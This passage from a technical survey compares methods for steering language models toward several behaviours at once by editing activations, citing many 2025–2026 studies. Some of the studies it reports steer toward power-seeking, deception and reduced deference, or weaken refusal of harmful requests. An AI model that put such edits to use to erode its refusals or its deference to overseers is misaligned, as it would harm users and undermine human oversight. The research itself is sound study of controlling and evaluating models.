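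Two nearly opposed gradients still have a direction between them that improves both targets, but making the same progress along it takes a longer step. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, a step of length 1 along their bisector moves √((1 + c)/2) along each. This is 0.52 at a cosine of −0.45. At −0.98 it is 0.1, so the step must be ten times as long to move as far along each gradient as a step along that gradient alone.

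### Steps too long for the guarantee

The rules guarantee improvement only for very small steps. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad to train AI agents, warns that removing the conflict between two gradients doesn't ensure progress once the step has a finite size.

How long a step can safely be depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose a score starts out rising at rate r per unit of distance, and its gradient changes by at most L per unit. A step of length η then raises the score by at least

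ηr − ½Lη²

This is positive only if η is below 2r/L, so the guarantee allows only shorter steps when targets conflict, even though they then need longer ones. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) proves a similar limit on step size for a method that edits a generative model's initial random noise. The largest guaranteed gain is r²/2L. For our two gradients of length 1, r² is (1 + c)/2, so a cosine of −0.45 cuts each target's guaranteed gain to about a quarter of what it would be if we steered toward that target alone, and a cosine of −0.98 cuts it to a hundredth.

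Steering in practice often takes long steps, such as a fifth of an activation's length in Raj's experiments. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how much the slope changes in different directions. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion weights toward four behaviours, at three layers each, and estimated the curvature of a loss with respect to the steering vector in each of the 36 conditions. The loss was low if the model gave a high probability to a suitable first word, such as "Actually" for disagreeing honestly with a user. Across conditions, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest, so a step that is safe in one direction can be far too long in another.

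They called the 15 directions with the greatest curvature "sharp" and steered with only the part of the mean-difference vector that lay along them. The model then favoured the unwanted first word on 53% to 100% of its tests, depending on the condition. These rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the measure doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference.

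The results on generated text are more convincing. The sharp part made up only 1 to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, and removing it improved the text in all 25 conditions tested. Qwen2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With its sharp part removed, the same vector raised refusal to between 88% and 98%.

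A gradient backpropagated through the model's later layers probably tends toward sharp directions, because it gives most weight to whatever those layers amplify. A small probe's gradient has no such built-in tendency, but it can still point along sharp directions. One safeguard is to recompute the scores after each step and halve the step if any score fell. This takes little computation, but it only guards against falling scores, so the text may still get worse.

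Curvature also raises doubts about the test for conflict, because the ordinary dot product treats a unit of distance as equally important in every direction. *FishBack* (2026) instead measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Two gradients can conflict under one measure and agree under the other, as they did in the example with two weights. In tests on verb forms, *FishBack*'s edits disturbed other predictions less than standard methods did for the same change in the target. On models of about 8 billion weights, the median reduction in disturbance was 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold at early and middle layers. But the method needs a few hundred partial passes through the model for each case, which would be far too slow to repeat at every token.

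### Probes that point the wrong way

A conflict rule protects the scores it is given, so those scores have to rise and fall with the behaviour. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found some mean-difference vectors that reliably separated texts that showed a concept from texts that did not, yet made the model show less of the concept when added. They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention step, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Unlike steering vectors that fail on some prompts, these had the reversed effect on average across prompts, and the effect generally grew with steering strength.

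With such a score, a conflict rule does harm. Suppose the probe for target B is inverted, so every step that raises its score moves the text away from B. If A's gradient would have helped B, it conflicts with the gradient of B's probe, and the rule removes the helpful part.

Torop and colleagues can identify inverted vectors without generating any text. They steer one head and look at later heads that detect the same concept. If those heads detect the concept less strongly, the vector is probably inverted. They used this test to decide when to flip a vector's sign in inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. The flips improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The study covers only single heads, so we don't know how often a probe of a whole layer's activation is inverted.

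Other probes can't be used to steer what they detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to make a model answer correctly more often, using directions that included a probe's weights and the gradient of a probe's score. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions. The tests were small, and correctness is probably harder to steer than tone, but the result is a good reason to test each probe alone before combining it with others.

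### K-Steering, the nearest working system

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced K-Steering, which follows most of the procedure above. It trains one classifier to recognise all the behaviours and steers along the classifier's gradient. The classifier is the small one from the compute estimate, with two hidden layers of 256 units and one output per behaviour. K-Steering trains it on the activation at the last token of each text, then uses it to edit the activations at every token.

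The loss is the average output for the behaviours to avoid minus the average output for the targets. (These are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities.) One step is

h' = h − α·∇L(h)

where L is the loss and α the step size. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so K-Steering adds its targets' gradients with equal weights. It has no conflict rule, and a target with a long gradient can dominate the others. Its directions do vary with the activation, though only in jumps. This kind of network is made of flat pieces, and the gradient stays constant within each piece.

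The researchers used GPT-4o mini to build two data sets. ToneBank, on which plain addition produced too little of many requested tones, has six tones here. DebateMix has ten styles of argument, such as appealing to precedent or shifting the burden of proof. The researchers compared K-Steering with the average of the targets' mean-difference vectors, which is plain addition with equal multipliers, and with vectors from an unsupervised method called Deep Causal Transcoding. For every method and combination of targets, they searched for the largest step at which a judge model still rated the text coherent.

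To measure success, they trained a separate classifier on the model's final layer and recorded how much steering raised the average probability of the requested targets. Each cell gives K-Steering first and plain addition second:

| Targets | ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | ToneBank, Mistral 7B | DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.46, 0.24 | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.02 |
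| 2 | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.09, 0.12 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.08 |

K-Steering beat plain addition in 14 of the 15 cases. The paper reports that K-Steering won or tied in all 15, but its table shows plain addition ahead in the remaining case, two tones on Mistral. Deep Causal Transcoding tied with K-Steering once and otherwise lost to it.

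The gains shrink as targets are added, but much of the decline comes from how they are measured. The classifier's probabilities for all the tones sum to 1, so the average for three targets can't exceed 1/3. Without steering, that average is 1/6 across all combinations of the six tones. The largest possible gain is therefore about 0.17 for three tones and 0.83 for one. OLMo's gain of 0.09 for three tones is a little over half the maximum, while its gain of 0.37 for one tone is less than half.

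A more serious problem is that the measure averages over the targets, so a strong effect on one can hide a weak effect on another. The table therefore doesn't show whether K-Steering produces several behaviours together or just one of them more strongly.

Scores from a judge model gave weaker support. For each of the 15 cases, the researchers took the combination of targets with the largest difference between K-Steering and plain addition, as measured by the classifier, and had the judge score 100 answers from each method. The judge and the classifier gave the same winner in 10 cases. Random guessing would match the classifier at least that often about 15% of the time. With three targets, the judge scored plain addition higher in three of five cases.

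K-Steering damaged general knowledge less than plain addition did. On a small set of multiple-choice questions, its average scores matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places in every case, while plain addition lowered Llama's score from 0.573 to as low as 0.528. The exact match could mean that K-Steering does not affect unrelated abilities, or that its edits have little effect on this kind of question.

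The experiments with several steps per token are consistent with the limit on step length. On Llama, scores for one pair of styles improved gradually over ten steps when the step size was at most 1. They peaked after two steps at sizes of 2.6 and 3, and larger steps soon made the text incoherent. Across the six pairs tested, taking several steps didn't clearly beat taking one well-chosen step. K-Steering and plain addition did about equally well when applied at every layer.

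K-Steering can also steer away from behaviours by reflecting an activation across the plane perpendicular to the gradient, which reverses the activation's component along the gradient. For six of ten debate styles, this worked better than removing a mean-difference vector, but it worked worse for most tones.

Ghasemi and colleagues object that K-Steering's classifier covers a fixed set of behaviours, so adding a behaviour requires retraining. K-Steering also did poorly in a later comparison of methods for several targets. It would still be convenient for testing the conflict rules. One could keep the classifier, compute a separate gradient for each target, and compare three ways of combining the gradients: K-Steering's average, an average of normalised gradients, and a conflict rule. The test would need at least three targets, equal step lengths and a separate score for each target in the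 generated text.

*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (2025) would be another candidate. It also edits activations along gradients for several attributes, but aims for a chosen score on each rather than the highest possible.

### Conflict rules at run time in other fields

*SPREAD* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2025) already uses MGDA at inference time, but in a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a finished result over many small steps. The model generates solutions to optimisation problems with several objectives. At each step, *SPREAD* computes the gradients of the objectives with respect to the current candidate solution, combines them with MGDA, and moves the candidate in the resulting direction. The network's weights stay fixed, as they do in steering.

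MGDA alone tends to leave the candidates bunched together, so SPREAD also pushes them apart to cover more of the Pareto front. After each step, it keeps the best set found so far. It matched or beat leading methods on standard optimisation benchmarks. The proof that every step improves all the objectives covers only the version that doesn't push the candidates apart.

Two differences make this result hard to carry over to language models. In its basic setting, SPREAD can compute the true objectives and their gradients, whereas steering has only a probe's estimates of them. A diffusion model can also repair an early mistake because it revises the whole candidate at every step. Most language models can't revise a token once they have written it, so a poor early edit affects the rest of the answer.

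In robotics, *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026) ranks a robot's goals by priority and removes from each goal's gradient whatever overlaps with the gradients of more important goals. It does this at the first quantity that the conflicting goals would both change, because the structure of the conflict is no longer visible once the gradients reach the robot's joints. A similar method for language models would make the correction at the layer where two behaviours first interfere, but nobody has shown how to find that layer.

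### Turning merged weights into steering vectors

Instead of bringing a training rule to activations, one can combine behaviours in the weights and convert the result into steering vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start by fine-tuning a separate small weight change for each behaviour. Adding these changes to the model with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on is called task arithmetic, and it makes every activation a function of the strengths. For small strengths,

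h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁·∂h/∂s₁ + s₂·∂h/∂s₂ + …

Each derivative gives the direction an activation moves as the strength of one behaviour's weight change increases. Averaging it over many prompts gives a fixed steering vector. The approximation error grows with the square of the strengths and with the curvature of h(s), so long steps are a problem here too.

They tested three behaviours that can easily appear together: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. They steered three models toward every combination at a single layer, and trained classifiers checked whether each requested behaviour was present. These are averages over the three models:

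| Method | Requested behaviours present |
|---|---|
| First-order steering, with corrected merging | 46.4% |
| First-order steering, with task arithmetic | 42.6% |
| Linear-AcT (best existing steering method) | 30.3% |
| Mean-difference vectors | 27.4% |
| RE-Control | 12.9% |
| Task arithmetic on the weights themselves | 78.2% |
| Corrected merging of the weights themselves | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement over earlier steering methods came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, on which first-order steering reached 64.7% and the next best method 25.4%. On Gemma 4 E2B, the lead was only 32.0% to 31.3%. RE-Control follows a probe's gradient but scored low, so following the gradient does not guarantee success, although RE-Control was not designed to combine behaviours.

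The gap between steering and merged weights is large, perhaps partly because merging changed every layer and steering changed only one. But the merged models usually produced the requested behaviours, so the three behaviours are clearly compatible, and steering's failures to produce them were caused by the edit.

To counter interference, the "corrected merging" in the table adds a further learned weight change for each combination of behaviours, multiplied by the product of their strengths. A product such as s₁·s₂ has zero slope when both strengths are zero, so the approximation above would lose these corrections, and Kunda and colleagues need a more general version to keep them. The same problem affects any correction that acts only when two behaviours are active together, because steering vectors computed one behaviour at a time from an unsteered model contain no information about it.

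Their comparison of merging methods also includes TIES, a rule for resolving conflicts between weights. TIES keeps the largest 20% of each behaviour's weight changes, and where the behaviours disagree about the sign of a change, it keeps only the changes whose sign has the larger total. It reached 60.9%, well below the 78.2% from simply adding all the weight changes. The trimming may have caused much of the drop, because a version that thinned out the changes by a different method reached 77.8%, though this was still no better than plain addition.

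## Making steering vectors perpendicular

When two steering vectors are perpendicular, adding one doesn't move the activation along the other. Orthogonalisation makes vectors perpendicular by subtracting their overlap before they are added. It needs no gradients, and it seems to directly fix the cancellation that leaves some targets with too little steering under plain addition. How well it works depends on which vector the overlap is subtracted from, and on whether perpendicular vectors also affect the text independently.

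### Which vector to change

Take two directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, with cosine c. The standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, keeps u₁ and replaces u₂ with

w₂ = u₂ − c·u₁

With more than two vectors, Gram–Schmidt subtracts from each one its components along all the vectors already processed. PCGrad makes a similar subtraction, but only if the dot product of the two vectors is negative, and it corrects both vectors. Gram–Schmidt corrects only one of the two, and it also removes positive overlap, even though that overlap helps both targets.

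For example, the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone have a cosine of 0.46 at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both directions at strength 1 moves the activation 1.46 along each. After Gram–Schmidt, the same strengths move it 1.00 along the first and 1.25 along the second. PCGrad would not change the sum. A smaller movement can be safer if 1.46 would degrade the text, but lowering the strengths would also reduce the movement.

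If the overlap is negative, the result depends on the order. With strengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45, as in the earlier example, the activation moves as follows:

| Method | Along u₁ | Along u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 2.35 | −0.26 |
| Weaker vector made perpendicular to the stronger | 2.80 | −0.46 |
| Stronger vector made perpendicular to the weaker | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | 2.23 | 0.80 |

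Changing the weaker vector makes the second target's shortfall worse. The subtraction removes the part of that vector that opposed the first target, but the stronger vector still moves the activation 1.26 away from u₂. Changing the stronger vector instead removes that movement, so the activation moves the full 1.00 toward u₂. The vector whose target is at risk should therefore be left unchanged.

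Orthogonalisation also shortens the vector it changes to √(1 − c²) of its original length, where c is the cosine between the two vectors. This fraction is 0.89 at a cosine of −0.45 and 0.44 at −0.9. Rescaling the shortened vector to its original length also multiplies any error in estimating it, by a factor of 2.3 in the second case.

This may help explain a result in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). Making the vectors for all of the Big Five personality traits perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so the method orthogonalises only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Read literally, that rule excludes agreeableness and neuroticism, whose cosine is −0.55, even though negative overlap is the kind that leaves a target with too little steering.

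### Setting levels instead of adding

Plain addition pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, set each activation to a chosen level instead. For one trait with direction u, they find the average position along u of activations with the trait and of activations without it, and call these levels +1 and −1. (In practice they adjust the two ends to the range over which steering works best.) The edit is

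h' = h + (p − h·u)·u

where p is the position that corresponds to the requested level. An activation already at that level doesn't move, and applying the edit twice has the same effect as applying it once.

With two traits, the second edit can undo the first. The vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine of 0.87 in Llama 2 7B, so moving an activation 1 unit along one also moves it 0.87 along the other. To avoid this, Ogasawara and colleagues write the activation as

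h = r + z₁·u₁ + z₂·u₂

where r is the part perpendicular to both vectors. They then set the coordinates z₁ and z₂ to the requested levels and leave r unchanged.

They prove that this gives exact control if no steering vector is a weighted sum of the others. The method can reach any combination of levels, setting one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, the order in which they are set doesn't matter, and nothing outside the space spanned by the steering vectors changes.

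The guarantee is limited because the two vectors are perpendicular only in the new coordinates. In the model's own activation space they keep their original angle. With a cosine of −0.45, raising z₁ by 2.8 and z₂ by 1 adds 2.8·u₁ + u₂ to the activation, which is the same as plain addition. The coordinate z₂ rises by 1, as the theorem guarantees, but the activation moves 0.26 in the direction opposite u₂. Moving it 2.8 along u₁ and 1 along u₂ would require strengths of 4.08 and 2.83, and would increase the length of the edit from 2.51 to 3.77. The theorem doesn't establish which of these measures the later layers respond to, or how the edit affects the text.

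A test by Ogasawara and colleagues shows the gap. They wanted a model to be warm without being sycophantic, as a therapist should be. The unsteered model preferred the sycophantic answer to 85.0% of questions and the warm answer to 61.5%. Plain addition lowered sycophancy to 51.5%, but it also lowered warmth to 30.0%. Setting levels in the joint coordinates gave the same sycophancy and 43.0% warmth, still 18.5 points below the unsteered model. The researchers suggest that some training examples mixed the two traits, and they had almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic.

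They also measured how far they could steer one trait while holding a second at level −1 or +1. Each cell gives the average range with the second trait at −1, then at +1. The multiple-choice figures are differences between the model's scores for the two answers, and the free-text figures are points on a judge's 10-point scale.

| Test | Plain addition | Setting levels one at a time | Setting levels in joint coordinates |
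|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 1.55, 1.79 | 3.22, 3.04 | 3.22, 3.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, multiple choice | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.47, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, free text | 1.95, 2.79 | 0.09, 0.16 | 2.24, 3.29 |

In the first row, nearly all of the improvement comes from setting levels, with little from the joint coordinates. On Qwen, plain addition had the widest range when the second trait was at +1, where both targets are being raised. In free text, the joint coordinates beat plain addition by 15 to 18%, while setting levels one at a time had almost no effect, despite its good multiple-choice results on the same model.

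The joint coordinates removed the dependence on order. Without them, a trait's score varied by 0.98 on average with the strength of the other trait when the scored trait was set first, and by 0.36 when it was set last. With them, the score varied by 0.83 in either order. This is more than 0.67, the average of the two orders without joint coordinates, so the method spreads the interference evenly across the traits but doesn't reduce it compared with setting them one after the other. Under plain addition, the score varied by 1.51.

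### One rotation for all targets

ORBIT, from Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations instead of adding to them. Before generation, it finds two axes for each target: the mean-difference direction, and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around that mean. It then computes a set of perpendicular axes for the space that all of these span together. For each new token:

1. Take the dot product sₖ of the activation with each target's mean-difference direction uₖ, scaled to length 1.
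2. Give each target a weight gₖ = max(0, −sₖ). Targets that the activation already points toward get zero.
3. Add the directions with these weights, Σ gₖ·uₖ, and scale the sum to length 1. Call the result t. If all the weights are zero, leave the token alone.
4. Split the activation into the part inside the joint space and the part perpendicular to it.
5. Replace the inside part with a vector of the same length that points along t, and add the perpendicular part back.

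The edit doesn't change the activation's length or its component outside the joint space. An optional last step, the boost, adds some of each target's steering vector with the same weights. ORBIT does this before the attention and feed-forward steps in every layer.

Although the joint axes are perpendicular, the targets' own directions are not, and step 3 adds those directions without making them perpendicular. Suppose u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of −0.45, and an activation in their plane has dot products of −2.8 and −1 with them. The weights are then 2.8 and 1, so t points along the same sum that worked against the second target before. The rotation changes the dot products to 3.5 and −0.39. Both improve because the edit also discards the activation's old position in the plane, but the second is still negative.

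These are the results for three targets, with the average judge score first and the geometric gain (the measure that rewards balance across targets) in brackets:

| Benchmark and model | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.22 | 5.49 (−0.13) | 4.96 (−0.06) | 5.79 (+0.02) |
| ToneBank, Qwen2.5 7B | 5.21 | 5.62 (−0.02) | 5.24 (0.00) | 5.59 (+0.59) |
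| ToneBank, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 5.74 (−0.07) | 4.88 (−1.01) | 5.65 (+0.24) |
| TraitFactory, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.92 | 2.33 (+0.11) | 1.92 (0.00) | 3.75 (+0.99) |
| TraitFactory, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.79 | 1.84 (+0.06) | 1.82 (0.00) | 3.18 (+0.61) |
| TraitFactory, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.86 | 2.21 (+0.99) | 1.85 (+0.01) | 3.83 (+1.22) |

ORBIT's advantage is large for traits such as deception and humour, and small for tones. With three tones, plain addition had slightly higher average scores on the two larger models, but ORBIT's gains were better balanced. Many targets did not improve under ORBIT, although Ghasemi and colleagues take the positive geometric gains as confirmation that all targets improve together. Their other measures show that, with three tones, only 39 to 48% of the requested tones improved, and on Llama 3.2 3B the worst-off tone lost 0.99 points, exactly as much as under plain addition.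 With three traits, 58 to 72% improved.

K-Steering may have been at a disadvantage because its classifier here had hidden layers half as wide as in the original work. MAT-Steer, which learns its vectors and gates in training, barely changed the traits. With three traits on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average score from 1.71 to 1.78. ORBIT raised it to 3.46 but lowered coherence from 97.5 to 91.1.

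ORBIT can also raise one target and lower another by reversing a direction. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised casual tone from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered expert tone from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell by 10 points. These two changes reinforce each other, however, since a casual answer usually sounds less expert.

To test whether the joint space matters, Ghasemi and colleagues rotated activations for each target separately, then summed or averaged the changes. They also applied the rotations one after another, in each order, and tried keeping only the part of the second change that was perpendicular to the first target's plane. None of these methods moved sycophancy when the other target was empathy. Applying the full rotations in sequence raised empathy from 6.75 to 7.31 if the empathy rotation came last, but didn't raise it if that rotation came first.

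For concise and expert tones, whose vectors have a cosine of −0.45, the differences were much smaller. ORBIT's mean score across the two tones was 7.03, and simple averaging's was 6.91. All the scores in these two tests are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests only 16 answers per method, so a gap of 0.12 is negligible.

It is also unclear how much the rotation contributes to ORBIT's results. In a test on pairs of traits with Qwen2.5 7B, the model scored 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with rotation and the full boost. The rotation added 0.30 points and the boost another 1.08. The boost is itself a form of addition, but it acts only on tokens pointing away from a target, and ORBIT applies it at every layer. Plain addition used one layer and treated all tokens alike. A fair test of the joint space would give plain addition the same weights and layers.

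### Keeping what the targets share

Making steering vectors fully perpendicular discards overlap that might help several targets at once. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MSRS, a method that keeps this overlap in a shared subspace and gives each target a private subspace. These subspaces divide up part of the activation space and are all perpendicular to one another.

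MSRS first averages the activations for each target's examples and forms a shared subspace from the few directions that account for most of these averages. For each target in turn, it then removes the shared subspace and the private subspaces of all earlier targets from the activations, and takes the main directions of what remains. A complex target can get more dimensions than a simple one. The order of the targets matters, as in Gram–Schmidt, because each private subspace excludes directions already assigned to earlier targets. MSRS also doesn't subtract the activations of examples that lack the behaviour, so the shared subspace may include much that is unrelated to any target.

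MSRS then trains an edit within these subspaces, along with a small network that uses each activation to set how strongly to apply each dimension. A penalty keeps the learned directions close to the original ones. Because of this training, MSRS is closer to fine-tuning than the other methods in this section, although the model's own weights stay fixed.

The clearest evidence for separating the targets comes from steering Llama 3 8B toward both following instructions and refusing unsafe requests. When Jiang and colleagues trained for both targets in one common space, the win rate for instruction following rose from 0.12 to 0.30, but the refusal score fell from 0.491 to 0.451. With MSRS, the two scores rose to 0.36 and 0.529. However, on BBQ, a test of social bias, the default version of MSRS did no better than the common space.

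Performance was best when the shared subspace took up about 20 to 40% of the dimensions, and it fell when the researchers removed that subspace or let it fill the whole space. Steering helped less as targets were added. Of the ten targets, most improved clearly when steered in groups of two to four, but some fell to their unsteered level or below in groups of nine or ten. Jiang and colleagues think this happens because dominant targets, such as refusal, take over the shared subspace.

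Both the MSRS and ORBIT studies tested Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness and related qualities, with GPT-4o as judge on a scale from 0 to 4. Each cell gives helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and lower verbosity is better:

| Method | Tests by Jiang and colleagues | Tests by Ghasemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.76, 3.41, 2.33 | 3.47, 3.68, 2.71 |
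| MAT-Steer | 3.84, 3.63, 2.29 | 3.23, 3.46, 2.89 |
| MSRS | 3.89, 3.96, 2.04 | 3.26, 3.48, 2.71 |
| ORBIT | not tested | 3.47, 3.76, 2.50 |

MSRS improved all three qualities in its developers' tests, but in the ORBIT study it made helpfulness and coherence worse and left verbosity about the same. MAT-Steer improved all three in the MSRS tests and worsened all three in the ORBIT study. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best overall. Differences in prompts and tuning can evidently outweigh the differences between methods, so neither column shows which method is better.

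### Vectors that overlap less from the start

Overlap can also come from the examples used to build the vectors. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) steered models toward 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation, in workplace scenarios that each involve several of them. When the vectors were built by comparing answers that follow all of a scenario's values with answers that violate all of them, the average cosines between the vectors were 0.91 to 0.94, because they mostly captured compliance in general. After Gram–Schmidt, the later vectors kept only 5 to 30% of their length.

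Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) instead compares two answers to each scenario, one from a prompt that lists all the relevant values and one from a prompt that leaves one out. The researchers keep a pair only if a judge finds that the first answer follows the omitted value, the second doesn't, and both follow at least half of the others. This reduced the average absolute cosine between the steering vectors from 0.94 to 0.09 on Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.91 to 0.10 on Mistral 7B, and from 0.94 to 0.45 on Phi 3.5 mini.

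Some of that drop may be noise. Only 384 pairs passed the checks on Qwen, about 18 per value, and random error in the vectors pushes their cosines toward zero.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the answer followed every relevant value. For the rows marked "orthogonalised", the researchers applied Gram–Schmidt and gave less weight to unreliable vectors. For the other steering rows, they averaged all the differences.

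| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| VIAS | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| VIAS, orthogonalised | 61.9 | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Prompt and ordinary vectors | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Prompt and VIAS | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Prompt and VIAS, orthogonalised | 69.1 | 75.5 | 69.2 |

VIAS combined with a prompt did better than the prompt alone on all three models, but the difference was not statistically significant on Qwen or Mistral. Making the vectors perpendicular lowered compliance in five of the six comparisons.

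Mittal and colleagues also tested whether each vector controlled its own value. They divided the average change in the intended value by the average size of the changes in the others, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the intended value changed more than the others did on average. The ratio was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. Steering toward a value made Qwen and Mistral, whose vectors were nearly perpendicular, follow it *less* on average. Only Phi, whose vectors overlapped most, followed the intended value more. VIAS may therefore improve compliance through a better overall steering effect, without controlling the values separately.

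### Interaction after the steered layer

The main objection to orthogonalisation is that perpendicular vectors can still interact in later layers, so their joint effect may not be the sum of their separate effects. Suppose steering moves an activation's first two coordinates, x and y, which both start at 0, and a unit in the next layer outputs max(0, x + y − 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) at strength 0.8 leaves the output at 0, but adding both at that strength raises it to 0.6.

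Perpendicular vectors can also change the same behaviour without any such interaction. In five dimensions, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.45 with each of the five coordinate axes. If that direction controls some behaviour, steering along any of the axes increases it, even though the axes are perpendicular to one another. Orthogonalisation makes the steering vectors perpendicular to one another, but a vector's side effect on another behaviour depends on the angle between the vector and that behaviour's gradient.

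*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an apparent case of this. The study used five nearly perpendicular vectors to steer an AI agent toward traits such as persistence, tool use and deference. All five, including the one for deference, mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. The vectors still led to different actions, with the autonomy vector making the agent run code and the tool-use vector making it search the web compulsively.

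In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) studied steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two models, before and after partial and full orthogonalisation. They conclude that the traits remain somewhat coupled, which limits how independently each can be controlled. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that intervening on one direction can change how strongly later layers represent a perpendicular direction.

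*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), by contrast, compared directions that change how a model describes its appetite for risk with directions that change the risks it takes, and found that the two sets worked largely separately. Two kinds of steering vector kept 97% and 92% of their effect on behaviour after the self-description directions were removed. The separation has limits, because an effect that survives the removal of any one group of directions can still depend on several groups together. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) also cites a report that adding vectors works when they are nearly perpendicular, but it does not rely on this because it extracts a new direction for each combination of traits.

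Overlapping vectors don't always interfere, either. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of 0.60, yet steering toward nervousness changed nervousness much more than carelessness. Perpendicular vectors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for separate control. They do remove one source of interference, because steering toward one target no longer moves the activation along another target's vector. The MSRS results suggest this can help when training also adapts the edit to the model's output.

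Two further problems would remain even if later layers added the vectors' effects perfectly. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that a single steering vector can combine several concepts, and making it perpendicular to another vector doesn't separate them. The best direction for a behaviour also varies between regions of activation space. *Curveball Steering* found this more clearly for behaviours such as power-seeking than for stylistic traits such as humour. Two vectors may therefore be perpendicular on average even though the local directions they represent are not.

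## Steering one target while protecting another

Sometimes people want more of one target and no less of another. A company may want a warmer assistant, provided that it still refuses dangerous requests as often as before. A weighted sum can't express that condition, because a large enough gain in warmth always outweighs a loss in refusals. A constraint can:

raise A, subject to B ≥ b₀

Here b₀ is a floor, the lowest acceptable level of B.

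### Floors and weights

A floor lets one choose the minimum level of B directly, instead of choosing weights and accepting whatever level of B results. A standard method maximises A + λ·(B − b₀), where b₀ is the floor, and adjusts the weight λ during optimisation, raising it while B is below the floor and lowering it toward zero while B is above. This saves a lot of tuning, because the right weight can differ for every model and steering vector.

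A floor can also select settings that no weighted sum selects. In the earlier example of three models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), the balanced third model never minimised a weighted sum. If we minimise the first loss and require the second to be at most 0.7, we select the third model.

The best direction for a small edit that must not lower B is A's gradient, g_A, unless it conflicts with B's gradient, g_B. If they conflict, the best direction is g_A with the component that opposes g_B removed. This is PCGrad's correction applied only to A's gradient, so the edit does not raise B. A step of fixed length then moves √(1 − c²) times as far along g_A as it would without the constraint, where c is the cosine between the gradients. Protecting B therefore reduces A's progress by 11% at a cosine of −0.45 and by 56% at −0.9.

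### How much unprotected steering changes

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of steering on 17 datasets covering seven areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each time aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. They recorded the typical change on every dataset outside the steered area, counting improvements as well as losses.

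Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, while social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most. The largest deterioration, in social behaviour, reached 76%. When steering against hallucination, the typical change in other behaviours was larger than the improvement in hallucination in 13 of 15 combinations of method and model. Steering against bias produced an improvement larger than the side effects in 13 of 15 combinations. The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

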